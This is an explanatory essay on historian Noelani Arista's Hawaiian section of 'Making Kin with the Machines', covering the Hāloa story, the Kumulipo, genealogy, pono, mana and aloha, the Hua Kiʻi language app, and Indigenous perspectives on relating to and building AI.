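# Noelani Arista on Hawaiian genealogy and relations with AI

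## What is "Making Kin with the Machines", and what did Noelani Arista write in it?

*Making Kin with the Machines* is an essay by Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite about how people should relate to artificial intelligence. It draws on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, in which a person's kin can include animals, plants, winds and stones as well as other people. The essay proposes finding AI systems a place among those kin. People would then owe these systems respect and something in return for what the systems give them. The usual view is that AI is a tool or, in the essay's harsher word, a slave. The essay was published on July 16, 2018 in the *Journal of Design and Science*, a joint venture of the MIT Media Lab and the MIT Press.

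Arista, a historian of Hawaiʻi, wrote the Hawaiian part. It is roughly a thousand words long and introduces many terms with only brief definitions.

### From the printing press to AI

Arista is a Kanaka maoli (Native Hawaiian; plural Kānaka maoli) scholar from Honolulu who works mainly on nineteenth-century Hawaiian law, religion and government. Arista taught at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa when the essay appeared and has since moved to McGill University in Montreal. According to McGill Reporter's *Academic unit dedicated to Indigenous languages and knowledge takes shape at McGill*, Arista directs the Faculty of Arts Institute for Indigenous Research and Knowledges, approved in 2025. Some McGill pages with less recent information still list Arista as director of the Indigenous Studies Program. Arista also holds a Canada Research Chair in Indigenous Land, Governance and Language, according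 to McGill University's *Noelani Arista and Cindy Blackstock Recipients of New Canadian Research Chairs*.

Arista's historical research connects to AI because both involve moving knowledge into a new medium. Before the printing press arrived in 1820, Hawaiians kept their law, prayer, chant and history in memory, including some very long compositions. Arista studies how Hawaiian intellectuals trained to do this, how they structured memory, and what happened when writing came. *I ka wā ma mua, ka wā ma hope*, Arista's short statement connected with a 2019 workshop on Indigenous thought and AI, describes the interest in AI as "a continuation of the central concern" of this earlier research: getting ancestral knowledge into digital form.

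Arista gives the history behind that concern in "Indigenizing AI", a chapter of Lewis's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020). Hawaiians used writing and print to extend their oral tradition. They wrote down compositions they had memorized and produced new chants, prayers and songs, along with letters, journals and newspapers. The result is the largest body of text in any Indigenous language of North America. Hawaiian "thrives on the page", in Arista's phrase, but is endangered as a spoken language. Arista cites estimates that fewer than 300 native speakers remain, and most families now depend on schools and college courses to learn it.

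Much of what Hawaiians can still learn from their ancestors survives because people in the nineteenth century moved it into a new medium while they could. Arista wants to know whether that can happen again, but has reservations about the attempt. The 2020 chapter raises the possibility that computer memory will displace the elders and experts who have looked after knowledge until now. In the 2019 statement, Arista wants to maintain the old practice of kapu, which restricts access to some knowledge, because mistakes spread so quickly in digital formats.

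Arista's source for the central story in the 2018 essay is a column by Joseph Poepoe in the Hawaiian-language newspaper *Ka Hoku o Hawaii* of April 9, 1929, which Arista cites from a database. People once told the story aloud. It was later printed and then digitized, and Arista uses it in an argument about AI.

### How four people came to write it

Lewis, a professor of computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal, belongs to the Hawaiian diaspora. Adopted out of Hawaiian culture as an infant, Lewis began returning to it in 2014. The introduction to Lewis's position paper traces the essay to conversations with Arista. They had worked together on two video-game workshops in Honolulu and had talked for some time about how Hawaiians use digital technology to express their culture. Arista then found a call for essays on the theme "Resisting Reduction" and sent it to Lewis, suggesting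 it as a place for some of their ideas about Hawaiian ways of thinking about technology. Though the project began with Hawaiian ideas, the finished essay gives Cree and Lakota thought just as much room. Pechawis is an artist interested in Plains Cree culture and digital technology. Kite, an Oglala Lakota artist and composer, was then a doctoral student at Concordia.

The call set a tight timetable, with proposals of no more than 300 words due by March 2 and full essays of 3,000 to 5,000 words due by June 1. Joi Ito, the Media Lab's director, posted it on a personal blog, where it survives in the *February 2018 Archives*. Pechawis's footnotes cite a telephone call of May 9 and an email of May 22, so at least that part was still in progress in the last weeks. According to MIT's *Gary Zhexi Zhang Essayist and Emerging Artist* (2018), a notice about another winner, the journal received more than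 260 abstracts, invited 50 full essays and chose ten winners through double-blind review. Each winning essay earned $10,000.

The organisers had planned a book for 2019, but it appeared in 2021 as *Against Reduction*, by Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues, with an introduction by Kate Darling. It contains seven of the ten winning essays, and "Making Kin with the Machines" is the first chapter. An appendix reprints the manifesto that all the contestants had to answer.

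### Ito's manifesto and the reply to it

That manifesto is Ito's *Resisting Reduction* (2017). It argues against the Singularity, the idea that computing power will keep growing exponentially until AI surpasses humans and solves problems they could not. Ito regards this idea as a religion that grew out of an older worship of economic growth.

Ito's argument starts from biology. In an ecosystem many "currencies" circulate, such as the glucose and oxygen that plants make from sunlight, water and carbon dioxide. Each is useful only to certain organisms and there is no master currency, so the system regulates itself. Modern societies run on money and power, which people accumulate without limit. Ito compares corporations that grow this way to cancers, and thinks Singularity believers treat computation the same way. In *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, the version on Ito's own site,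 Ito proposes "extended intelligence" as an alternative. Ito says designers should stop picturing humans against machines and consider the larger system that contains both, including the designers themselves. They should aim at flourishing, which Ito defines as "a measure of vigor and health rather than scale or power".

Lewis and colleagues agree with a fair amount of this. When Ito writes that everything interconnects, they observe that Indigenous people have been saying so for millennia. But they object that Ito still puts human beings at the centre, citing mainly a sentence in which he welcomes the work of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, on guidelines for developing AI around human wellbeing. In place of extended intelligence, they propose an extended "circle of relationships" that would include machines, from the small programs that run in the background of a network to robot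 dogs and any strong AI that may eventually exist.

The IEEE sentence is weak support for so large a charge, because Ito was contrasting human wellbeing with economic impact, not ranking humans above other beings. Elsewhere in the manifesto he attributes flourishing to whole systems, and he closes by hoping that people will live in harmony with nature without controlling it. The four authors have a better case in what Ito left out. He gives machines a part in his system but doesn't discuss whether people might owe them anything, which is the question "Making Kin with the Machines" takes up.

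Arista's section is less critical of Ito than the joint opening, which calls the priority of human flourishing a "stubborn Enlightenment conceit". Arista keeps the word "flourishing" and writes that the concept is not new to Kānaka maoli, and that they already use it to judge whether conduct is correct. On this view, Ito picked a good standard, and Hawaiians have long applied it to land and people together.

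### Who is speaking

The essay has a joint opening, three parts in the first person, and a joint close. A line at the head of each first-person part shows which author "I" refers to. Arista's part comes first. Pechawis follows with wahkohtowin, the Cree idea of kinship within and beyond the family, and then Kite with wakȟáŋ, the Lakota idea of the sacred as that which cannot be understood. Lewis has no separate part. The headings matter because later writers tend to credit the whole essay to all four authors. Even the 2020 position paper quotes two of Arista's sentences about Hawaiian custom and attributes them to the group.

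Before the three parts, Lewis and colleagues say there is no single Indigenous epistemology, or way of knowing. They add that none of them speaks "for our particular communities, nor for Indigenous peoples in general". They want to start a discussion, and they invite criticism from their elders and the public.

Pechawis personally repeats the disclaimer and admits to an imperfect grasp of Cree understanding, but Arista does not repeat it. Arista's pages are one historian's proposal, built from stories and customs that many Hawaiians share. Because Arista writes about what "kānaka maoli ontologies" (Hawaiian accounts of what exists) have to offer and about "our preference" for reciprocity, someone who read only those pages could easily take them for a statement of what Hawaiians believe about AI.

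### Arista's part in brief

Under the heading "Hāloa: the long breath", Arista suggests thinking of AI as ʻĀIna, a play on "AI" and the Hawaiian word for land, and so treating it as people should treat whatever nourishes them. Arista bases this on the story of Hāloa, the stillborn child from whose buried body the first taro grew. Arista argues that such stories taught Hawaiians to judge behaviour by balance and abundance over many generations, and that the lesson persists in customs such as not arguing while poi, the food pounded from taro, is on the table. AI as people now imagine it does badly by that standard, because it is a tool or slave that adds to its developers' power and wealth, which upsets relations between people and machines and among people themselves, and strains the earth. Arista ends with aloha, a word that covers regard, respect, intimacy and affection but that the tourist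 trade has reduced to a greeting. In 2015 Arista began a two-year Facebook project, "365 Days of Aloha", posting Hawaiian songs, chants and proverbs and asking for corrections to the translations. Arista draws on this experience to argue for humility, since teachers learn from their students and human beings are not above learning from new things such as AI. Arista does not claim that AI is conscious or alive, and the section does not mention the Kumulipo, the Hawaiian creation chant.

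### The Hawaiian words

Arista treats multiple meaning (kaona, which also covers hidden meaning) as the normal way of thinking among peoples of the Pacific. This is why a word's translation can change from one paragraph of the essay to the next.

ʻĀina is land, understood as that which feeds and sustains people. Arista first translates pono as "correct, harmonious, balanced, beneficial". She quotes King Kamehameha III, who used both words in 1843 when celebrating the restoration of Hawaiian rule. He declared "ua mau ke ea o ka ʻāina i ka pono", which Arista translates to mean that righteousness keeps the land alive. Arista takes pono to be a measurement as well as a virtue. People can tell whether things are pono only by looking at the health of the land and of the people on it, so an arrangement that enriches one person while others or the land decline is not pono.

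Mana is power, life force or prestige. Because it can pass between those in a relationship, Arista can ask how much mana AI might have and who gains it when people use AI. Words can hold mana too. In the 2020 chapter, Arista explains that the ancestors' remembered words still carry the mana of the speakers and of the decisions they made. Repeating a proverb or chant lets that mana continue.

ʻIke is knowledge and know-how, including what earlier generations passed on. Arista sometimes translates it as "data" when writing about computers, but warns in the 2019 statement against reducing customary knowledge to something impersonal, since people have always received it through relationships with other people. They pass on much of it as moʻolelo, a word usually translated as "story" or "history", to which Arista adds "authoritative speech" and "succession of speech acts". A moʻolelo has authority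 because of the line of people who handed it down, so calling the Hāloa story a myth would miss its role as evidence in Arista's argument.

Moʻokūʻauhau is genealogy, an ordered account of descent that can include gods, land, plants and animals as well as people. Arista's part of the essay uses only the English word. The Hawaiian term appears in the 2020 chapter, listed with chant, prayer, song and moʻolelo as part of the context that Arista argues is necessary for programming meaning. Arista was thinking about genealogy well before turning to AI. In a line from the book *The Kingdom and the Republic*, quoted in Lewis's position paper, Arista writes that genealogical chants make plain "the inextricable connection between island home and successive generations of island people".

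## How does Hawaiian genealogy make kin of land and plants, and could AI be added?

In Hawaiian tradition, a plant can be a person's elder brother. In the genealogy, the plant comes before the people who eat it, and they behave differently at meals because of this. Arista based the Hawaiian part of "Making Kin with the Machines" on the story of how this kinship began.

### The brother who became taro

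Wākea, whose name Arista translates as the broad expanse of the sky, had a child with his daughter Hoʻohōkūikalani, who brought forth the stars. The child, Hāloa, was stillborn. His body was planted in the earth, and the kalo (taro) that came to sustain Hawaiians grew from it. A second son was given his dead brother's name, and Hawaiians trace their line to him. The name suits both brothers because Hāloa means "long breath" and *hā* is also the word for the stalk of a taro leaf.

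Kalo (taro) is therefore the elder of the two. In the essay by Lewis and colleagues, Arista describes the plant caring for the person first. The elder Hāloa looks after the growth of his younger brother's body and goes on to feed every generation after him. People respond by farming kalo and pounding it into poi. They also avoid arguing at meals when poi is present, because it comes from Hāloa's body. Arista never states a duty to tend kalo as one would tend a brother. She lists farming among the everyday practices that rested on seeking pono, or balance, and the reader has to make the connection.

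Michelle Lee Brown, a Basque scholar who was then a doctoral student in Honolulu, describes the same custom in Lewis's position paper. Once the cover comes off the poi bowl, people let go of their anger and hold their "sharp tongues".

Arista calls Hāloa's story one of many that make up an "operating code", a term that here describes how people come to know things. One generation can learn only so much through its own thought, experience and senses, and stories like this one add the ʻike (knowledge) of those who came before. A child who learns to keep the peace over a bowl of poi is acting on a judgement about food and land that others made long ago, and may understand the reason only later. Arista adds that past and present affect each other in this scheme, so time is neither a line nor a circle.

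### The Kumulipo

The Hāloa story makes kin of one plant, while the Kumulipo, a creation chant, makes kin of most of the living world. Ravenscraft's *Ho‘onā‘ū*, an article for the US National Park Service, gives the chant's length as 2,102 lines. Kumukahi's *Moʻokūʻauhau*, a web guide to Hawaiian genealogy, gives 2,012, which looks like the same number with two digits swapped.

The chant has sixteen sections, called wā, or eras. McDougall (2016) explains in *Finding Meaning* that the first seven belong to Pō, darkness or night, and the other nine to Ao, light or day. In the chant, Pō is the time of the gods, and humanity comes out of it. Missionaries used the same two words for the times before and after Christianity, as if Pō meant ignorance.

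Coral is the first creature born in that darkness, followed by worms, starfish, sea cucumbers, sea urchins and shellfish. Plants come next, in pairs, one living in the sea and one on land. The land plant guards its partner, as the fern ʻēkahakaha guards the sea plant ʻēkaha. Later eras bring fish, insects and birds, then crawling things such as turtles and lizards, then the pig, the rat and the dog. Humans arrive only in the eighth era, as day breaks, beginning with the first woman, Laʻilaʻi. McDougall points to other pairs in the chant, such as male and female or god and human, and reads them as a form of pono in which each side needs the other and neither rules.

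From there the Kumulipo traces a family tree through more than eight hundred generations of chiefs to Kaʻīamāmao, an eighteenth-century chief. The chant made coral one of his oldest relatives, and it also served to establish his mana (power) and his rank above other people.

That second use mattered greatly in politics. King Kalākaua, whom the legislature elected in 1874, had a weaker link to the Kamehameha line than his rival, Queen Emma. He supported his claim with the Kumulipo, which belonged to his family, and had it printed in 1889. His sister Liliʻuokalani translated it into English after American-backed residents overthrew her government, starting while they held her prisoner in her palace. McDougall argues that both publications also defended the nation by showing outsiders how long Hawaiians had governed themselves.

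### How Hawaiians checked a genealogy

Because so much depended on descent, chiefs employed specialists who learned from childhood to memorize every generation. Kumukahi, drawing on the nineteenth-century historian David Malo, describes how these genealogists questioned people at the Hale Nauā, a house that a ruling chief set up for his relatives and advisers. A person who wanted to enter as a relative was asked "Who is your father, nauā?" and had to name him, then each earlier generation, up to ten in all. The genealogists then asked about the mother's side.

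The genealogists next decided how close the relationship was, from *pilipiliʻula* (as near as a brother) to *auahi lā* (a distant relative). The person could join only with their approval, which implies that they could refuse. The decision mattered because the people they admitted often held important government offices.

Genealogy still opens doors in Hawaiʻi. The Department of Hawaiian Home Lands, for example, requires proof of ancestry from people who seek its benefits.

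### Did Arista connect the Kumulipo with AI?

Arista discusses the Kumulipo in *Kilohana* (Arista 2017), a talk given in Montreal seven months before the 2018 essay came out. The chant does not appear in Arista's part of the essay. The talk is about *He Ao Hou* ("a new world"), a video game that Arista and others made in three weeks at a workshop in Honolulu. The game opens with the first lines of the Kumulipo. Arista had worked with the chant for twenty years, mostly as written text, and valued the game because it could bring back the sound and movement of a performance. In the talk, Arista links the chant to digital media but does not mention AI.

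Arista's 2019 statement and 2020 chapter both discuss AI, but neither mentions the Kumulipo. The chapter treats moʻokūʻauhau, or genealogy, as context for a program and does not propose a genealogy for the program itself. Stanford Law School's *Noelani Arista*, a short biography, describes a research aim of using machine learning to apply traditional ways of organizing knowledge to Hawaiian-language sources. That plan does not propose a genealogy for AI either, but uses AI to help people work with what their ancestors left. Arista may have connected the chant with AI in a lecture or a classroom, but these texts do not support crediting Arista with that argument.

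Arista may have left out the Kumulipo because the story of Hāloa suited the essay better. Hāloa's story ties kinship to food and mutual care, while chiefs used the Kumulipo to prove their rank. Unfamiliarity can't explain the omission, since Joseph Poepoe, whose newspaper column is Arista's source for Hāloa, also wrote about the Kumulipo.

Lewis's position paper comes a little closer to connecting Hawaiian genealogy with AI. Its unsigned introduction quotes Arista's line about genealogical chants, then describes relations that extend to the islands' other inhabitants and back in time to the ancestors. It also calls Hawaiian thought a good background for thinking about AI. But Arista wrote the quoted line in a history of the Hawaiian kingdom, and the working group behind the paper, which included Arista, made the connection from the chants to AI.

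Kari Noe, a Hawaiian animator who illustrated the position paper, has since put the opening lines of the Kumulipo on screen in a program. The program appears in the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's press release *UH part of $17M grant to improve AI through Indigenous knowledge*, and a Kauai Now report of the same title describes it as a way to teach those lines. It does not add AI to the chant.

### Kekuhi's proposal

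Kekuhi Kealiikanakaoleohaililani came closest to giving AI a genealogy, in *How do we Indigenously Interact with AI?*, an interview from the 2019 workshops in Honolulu on Indigenous protocol and AI. Kekuhi, a hula master from Hilo, reasons that she and her children must have some relationship to AI because they already deal with it every day. She says everything that means something to Hawaiians has a name or a title, so people should name the AI system and then its parts: the mineral in it, the silica, the electricity that runs through it. They should also create its cosmology, an account of where it came from. After that, they could claim the tie as "almost familial".

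Arista had already raised the idea in a post before the first workshop, *What does the future of AI look like?*, in which she asks what AI's cosmology is and what creation story "we can create". She went further at the workshop, in a remark that opens Lewis's position paper. She said that the rock and the human together "birthed this program", and that the human's faults get mixed in with the mineral. On this account, AI descends from both humans and rock, which is much older than humanity.

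Kekuhi also compares AI to a canoe, a net or a tattoo, as another extension of the people who make it. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 essay's contrast between kin and tools, since a canoe can have a name and a history and still be a tool. Hawaiian vocabulary also links tools and ancestry. Ravenscraft observes that *kūʻauhau*, the word for genealogy, contains *ʻauhau*, which means both the long bones of the thigh and upper arm and the wooden handle of a canoe builder's adze. Perhaps "almost familial" describes a made object that people treat with the respect due to its origins.

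Lewis imagines a different kind of descent in "Quartet", a sequence of poems with a prose background in the same position paper. A child grows up with three AIs that "would have genealogies, just like the kid". Each AI slowly becomes different from others of its type as it lives with a particular child, and that experience becomes its lineage. Kekuhi instead finds an AI's descent in its materials, which someone could start tracing today.

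### An illustration: the ancestors of a Hawaiian-language model

Suppose a team builds a model that writes Hawaiian, and the genealogists of the Hale Nauā ask where the model comes from. The answers below are invented for illustration, and neither Arista nor Kekuhi has drawn up such a list.

The model's nearest ancestors are its programmers and the text they trained it on. Much of that text would come from people who wrote for nineteenth-century newspapers, and the line continues back to those writers' teachers. It also runs through dictionaries to people like Mary Kawena Pukui, who began collecting words in her forties after decades of training in listening and remembering. Within a few steps, the line reaches people whom living Hawaiians count as their own kūpuna (ancestors and elders).

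A real but much smaller case is Hua Kiʻi, an app that gives the Hawaiian word for an object in a photograph. Arista and an all-Indigenous team made it during the second 2019 workshop. In Lewis's position paper, the engineers say they used an existing image-recognition model, trained to identify up to 90 kinds of object with English labels. They took translations from an online dictionary, and Arista and a graduate student, ʻIkaʻaka Nāhuewai, corrected them and filled the gaps. There was no Hawaiian word for "ski", for example. The engineers concluded that they had built "an English AI app with a veneer of Hawaiian", so an honest genealogy of the app would have to include the English-language model.

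Who programs an AI also affects its genealogical line. Keoni Mahelona, one of the Native Hawaiians building their own AI tools, told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that they "are the best ones to do this" (*Native Hawaiians developing sovereign AI data*, 2025).

The materials come next. Manufacturers make chips from silicon refined from quartz and wire them with mined metals. The electricity may come from a river, sunlight or burning oil. Kekuhi would want the name of each, and those names would be hard to find because few companies could say which mine supplied the metal in a given chip. Many don't disclose their training text either. On the ten-generation test, a commercial model's genealogy might be traceable for only two or three generations.

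Tracing an AI's genealogy is useful even to someone who doubts that AI can be kin, because it identifies the people and places that contributed to the model and shows where the record ends. It also covers what the technology leaves behind. Brown points out that manufacturers build devices to go out of date quickly, in casings that last for decades, and asks what will grow from soil full of electronic waste.

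### Who could admit a new relative?

Listing ancestors does not by itself make someone part of the family. At the Hale Nauā, genealogists questioned visitors to judge whether their genealogies were true and to catch anyone who had made up a lineage for the occasion. Kekuhi wants people to create a cosmology for AI and claim kinship based on it, a claim that would face the same objection.

Kekuhi replies with a general point about tradition. "Traditions didn't become traditions because they were static," she says. No grandmother tells a story exactly as she heard it, she says, because it has passed through another body, and people who can recreate a story can do so in their own spirit. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Local initiative seeks to bring Indigenous perspectives into the future of AI* (2025) reports a similar view from Lewis and Bryan Kamaoli Kuwada, who founded a laboratory for Hawaiian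 and Indigenous ideas of the future. They regard imagination as a traditional Hawaiian value.

The Kumulipo may be an example of a tradition that changed. Ravenscraft suspects that it is far older than the eighteenth century and that chanters amended it over time to include later chiefs. But those chiefs were born into a ruling family, so adding them did not change the rule of descent, as adding software would. Kekuhi shows that traditions can change, but someone still has to decide whether adding AI would be a good change.

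*Weaving Potentialities and AI* (Citizen, Herangi and Tawhiao, 2024) discusses AI in terms of whakapapa, the Māori counterpart of moʻokūʻauhau. In it, Hollie Tawhiao agrees that customs change. Māori adopted black clothing for funerals from outside, and since Covid some have attended by conference call. But Tawhiao insists that such changes are for Māori to decide. If Hawaiians set the same condition, someone would have to do the genealogists' job, and Kekuhi doesn't say who. Arista's 2020 chapter gives a reason to worry about leaving it to software developers, who may know how to code but not know the communal rules about who has authority to keep and pass on knowledge.

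AI might have a better claim to a genealogy of learning. According to Kumukahi, experts in a skill name their teacher, then their teacher's teacher, and so on, and hula dancers have such lineages. A language model depends on the words of earlier people, but no teacher took it on as a student. A dancer earns a place in a lineage through long study in a school, sometimes as far as a formal graduation, while a company can copy an archive without asking anyone.

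Families may also not want their genealogies in the archive. A Hawaiian proverb warns against drying out the bones of the ancestors, meaning that people should not discuss their forebears freely with strangers. Tawhiao recalls a respected Māori speaker who recited a whakapapa to a university audience in 2015 and afterwards made sure the recording was deleted. Tawhiao says that with today's AI, putting such a recital on a device would be "an absolute no". Anyone who wanted to give AI a genealogy by feeding it other people's would face this objection.

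### Elder and junior

If Hawaiians with the right authority did admit AI to the genealogy, the Hāloa story would not apply to it directly, because AI comes after everyone else and people made it. Kalo came before people and feeds them, and in the Kumulipo, coral, fish, birds and the rest of the animals are also senior to human beings. As Toni Herangi says of AI in the discussion by Citizen and colleagues, "it hasn't given birth to us, we've given birth to it".

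Herangi doesn't mean this as a dismissal. She compares AI to a mere, a short weapon usually carved from stone. The stone already has mauri, or life force, and becomes something different when people carve it and name it after an ancestor. Tawhiao accepts that AI has mauri too and thinks it might even qualify as a person, but adds that its whakapapa differs from a river's and its potential is limited.

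Some of the duties in the Hāloa story change if people are the elder sibling and AI the younger. Hawaiians owe kalo gratitude because it kept them alive, but AI has no comparable claim because it depends on people for its power and data. If anything, people would have to feed AI, as the elder brother fed them. Ashley Cordes, a Coquille scholar, writes in Lewis's position paper that AI needs a clean "data diet" and responsible people to provide it. Makers would also have to answer for what they had made, a duty that isn't in the Hāloa story but follows from Kekuhi's remark about human faults.

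The custom of keeping the peace around poi is harder to transfer to AI because it depends on the poi being Hāloa's body. The closest equivalent in a Hawaiian-language model is the ancestors' words, which by Arista's account still carry their mana. That would be a reason to treat the words with care wherever they appear, but it doesn't obviously extend to the program that arranges them.

In a society of ranks, a junior relative could also be a servant. According to Kumukahi, a person had to be related to a chief to serve in his house. These relatives learned from childhood to call him "my lord" and never to mention the relationship outside the household. Lewis and colleagues offer kinship as the alternative to treating AI as a slave, but calling AI a relative settles very little until someone says what sort of relative it is and what each side may ask of the other.

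Arista uses the Hāloa story as a model of a good relationship, and never claims that AI is an elder or descends from Hāloa. The name ʻĀIna suggests only a way of treating AI, so the objection is more of a problem for a reader who takes the story as proof of kinship than for Arista. Kekuhi's version offers another answer to the objection, because her AI has a mineral parent. People are senior to the program but not to the rock, so a Hawaiian who reasons from seniority would owe the first duties to the land that supplied the rock. Kite's Lakota part of the essay also traces AI back to the mines, but there the stones are themselves ancestors.

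## What does Arista's framing ask of people who make and use AI?

The Hawaiian part of the 2018 essay offers four ideas, ʻĀIna, pono, mana and aloha. Arista sets no rules for building or using AI, so readers have to work out what each idea requires. Arista's later work, which includes an app she helped build in 2019, is more practical and focuses more on relations among people than on relations with machines.

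### ʻĀIna and pono

In the essay by Lewis and colleagues, Arista writes that people should treat "these relations" with AI as they would "all that nourishes and supports us". Hawaiians look after the land that feeds them, so someone who followed the comparison would expect AI to be useful and would also accept some responsibility for its condition. The name ʻĀIna may not fit every AI. A system that damaged people's health or land would not nourish them, and Arista doesn't say how people should treat such a system.

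Pono, or balance, offers a way to judge AI. Arista thinks it makes little sense to reduce pono to "a measure of one" or to put an individual's benefit ahead of relationships. Answering well and earning a profit would not be enough to make a company's chatbot pono. People would also have to ask what happened to the river that cools the servers and to the community whose words trained the model. They would have to keep asking for a long time, because Arista describes Hawaiian leaders as planning for the generations after their own. Arista doesn't explain what to do when the answers conflict, for example when a data centre brings jobs to one town and takes water from another.

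In 1843, Britain returned the Hawaiian islands, which one of its naval officers had seized and held for five months. King Kamehameha III then spoke of righteousness keeping the land alive. Arista treats his words partly as a precedent, reading the king as applying old concepts to a new situation, and wants to do "something similar" with AI.

### Mana and aloha

In discussing mana, Arista asks who gains power when people and AI deal with each other. She answers that if AI is a tool or slave, the developers do. She says this one-sided arrangement also upsets relations among human beings, but doesn't explain how. The essay's jointly written ending gives one reason, that treating human-like beings as slaves also debases the master's other relationships. A simpler reason is that if one group takes most of the wealth and prestige from a technology built on everybody's words, everybody else has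 less say in what comes next. This reason doesn't depend on any view of what AI is.

A developer could apply the idea by asking who will gain standing after a product is released. For a program that translates Hawaiian, those who gain it might be the company, the speakers who recorded their voices for it, or the teachers whose work it supports or replaces.

Arista calls aloha a "moral discipline" and asks how people would create AI with it as a guide. She answers by describing her Facebook project, "365 Days of Aloha", rather than proposing a design. She had planned to explain the word's depths of meaning gradually, but found that definitions needed much more context. She imagined she "was training a virtual audience" and began adding images, video and recordings of songs, chants and hula. She calls her exchange with readers and students *aʻo aku aʻo mai*, teaching and learning in both directions.

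In Arista's framing, aloha would require AI developers to admit errors in public and learn from the people who point them out. In 2025, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, state legislators were considering a bill to create an "aloha intelligence institute" at the University of Hawaiʻi. By Arista's standard, an institute would need to accept correction in the same way to deserve "aloha" in its name.

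### Hua Kiʻi, an app built in a week

Arista had a chance to put some of this into practice in May 2019, at the second of two Honolulu workshops on Indigenous protocol and AI. Running Wolf and Arista (2020), in *Indigenous Protocols in Action*, describe how six participants found that they all worked on reviving Indigenous languages and decided to spend the week building something. They considered the Crow, Gadigal and Northern Cheyenne languages, then chose Hawaiian out of respect for their hosts.

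Joel Davison, a Gadigal and Dunghutti engineer from Sydney, designed the screens. Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne computer scientist, handled the image recognition, and Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist, connected its English labels to Hawaiian words. Arista and ʻIkaʻaka Nāhuewai, a musician and graduate student in Hilo, supplied and checked those words. Caroline Running Wolf, who is Crow, managed the project. Arista and Nāhuewai were used to joining such projects as "cultural consultants", which too often meant certifying a commercial product as traditional. This time they helped choose the project and worked on it until the end.

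Hua Kiʻi had to recognize the object in a photograph before it could supply a Hawaiian word. The team didn't have the time or the pictures to train a model for this, so they spent an afternoon comparing existing ones. A model with 1,000 labels could identify a dog's breed but couldn't label it "dog", and translating all those subcategories wasn't feasible. They chose a simple open-source model with 90 labels.

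"Backpack" had several Hawaiian equivalents, unlike "ski", which had none. When Arista and Nāhuewai asked about "backpack" on social media, people from Maui and Hawaiʻi Island favoured one set of terms and people from Oʻahu and Kauaʻi another. In "Indigenizing AI", Arista calls recording such differences a first step towards a dictionary that reflects how people speak in different places. The engineers' list left little room for these differences because it matched each English label with one Hawaiian term.

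Davison's plan for later versions would help by showing users several possible words and letting them vote for one, or suggest another and explain when to use it. This resembles how Arista asked for corrections on Facebook, but voting could let a majority of learners displace an older usage that only a few people know.

Nāhuewai chose the app's name after discussing it with the team. *Hua* is short for *hua ʻōlelo*, "word", and also means "fruit" or "seed". *Kiʻi* means "image", and also "to fetch" or "to pick". A beginner can read the name as "word picture". The other meanings compare the Hawaiian language to ripe fruit that will fall and go to waste if nobody picks it. Arista explains that a Hawaiian name can carry hopes for the growth of a child or a project, and this one expresses a wish to nourish people with their own language.

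In *Development Process for Hua Kiʻi and Next Steps*, the engineers explain their remark about a "veneer of Hawaiian". They kept English off the screen by using icons, but the people who trained the model had already decided which objects it could recognize. It could identify a fire hydrant, for which the team supplied the Hawaiian term *paipu kinai ahi*, but taro, the plant at the centre of Arista's 2018 argument, was not among its 90 labels.

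In 2020, Arista told the University of Hawaiʻi that she was still "most proud" of this group's work. She said that eating and going to the beach together became the basis for good relations and for the work itself. Hua Kiʻi puts her framing into practice, but it is a more persuasive example of how people should build AI together than of how they should treat it.

The team saw the app as a small step towards Kuanoʻo, an imagined assistant whose name means thoughtful or comprehending. A person wearing a headset would hear Hawaiian stories and knowledge about the land where they stood. Michael Running Wolf wrote in *Dreams of Kuanoʻo* that most of the technology already existed, though not for Indigenous languages, and that conversational AI was still missing. Conversational AI is now common, but a Hawaiian assistant still needs good Hawaiian data.

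### Elders, restricted knowledge and learners' shame

Arista's 2020 chapter qualifies a suggestion made two years earlier, that ethical Indigenous approaches to AI might begin with relations between humans and machines. She writes that "we would be remiss" to argue this while neglecting relations within Indigenous communities themselves. Many Hawaiians have lost their language and feel orphaned from their ancestors, and in Arista's view kinship with a machine does not repair that.

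Arista's fear that computer memory will replace elders comes from the way Hawaiians used to learn. Students listened, repeated and kept the words "in the guts", and caring for knowledge tied them to the people who taught it. A program that answers every question could preserve the knowledge but make those ties unnecessary. Arista asks at what point developers will call on knowledge keepers, and thinks institutions should train people in both Hawaiian and computer science.

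Arista thinks authority should come from expertise, so hiring just any Hawaiian as an adviser would not satisfy her. She criticizes a trend of giving people authority because of their identity or their performance of it, and hopes it will be a "passing fad". Her demand is harder to meet than a call for representation, since she also says that few people trained in customary knowledge have degrees in computing.

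In her 2019 statement, Arista wants to put Hawaiian knowledge back into people's everyday lives and also to guard some of it through kapu, the old practice of restriction. She leaves the tension between these aims unresolved. They are compatible if someone decides what to share and with whom, but a chatbot open to everyone gives all its users access to the same knowledge. Arista doesn't list what developers should leave out. She does suggest that island communities might set limits on overdevelopment, which a developer could take as a reason not to build some things at all.

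In Marketplace's *What we can learn from an Indigenous approach to AI* (2022), Arista describes a more hopeful use of AI. She points out that ordinary smart speakers strengthen children's English or other colonial languages in homes where parents want more Hawaiian. Learners could instead practise Hawaiian with an AI that has a "chatty personality". They often feel guilt or shame about speaking badly, and may feel less of it with a machine that they think won't judge them. They could practise in their own time and then find the courage to speak with other people. This partly answers her worry about elders, because the learner is meant to return to the community. It is unclear whether learners would do so, since the ease of practising with a machine might also give them a reason to stay at home.

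When the interviewer asked for an example of technology built around kinship, Arista described virtual reality works. One was *Piko*, for which the Hawaiian filmmaker Chris Kahunahana spent whole days and nights below Mauna Kea so that viewers could watch the clouds, rain and stars pass over. The kinship here is between people and a place, and the technology helps people feel it.

Arista also said she had just finished editing an essay on "Maoli intelligence", now a chapter in the collection *Imagining AI*. She said it deals with the assumption that technology belongs to the future and Native people to the past. She replied that "the past is not past", because what came before makes the future possible. She was recruiting Indigenous doctoral students in computer science, who could work face to face with communities.

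### Who controls the data?

Arista describes the Hawaiian archives of text, sound and film as already "a living source of artificial intelligence". If the intelligence is in what the ancestors left, controlling the archive matters more than owning a particular program. Yet she says data sovereignty "is not about legality" in this setting. Hawaiians need recognition for their knowledge, and money and institutions to help them study and organize it.

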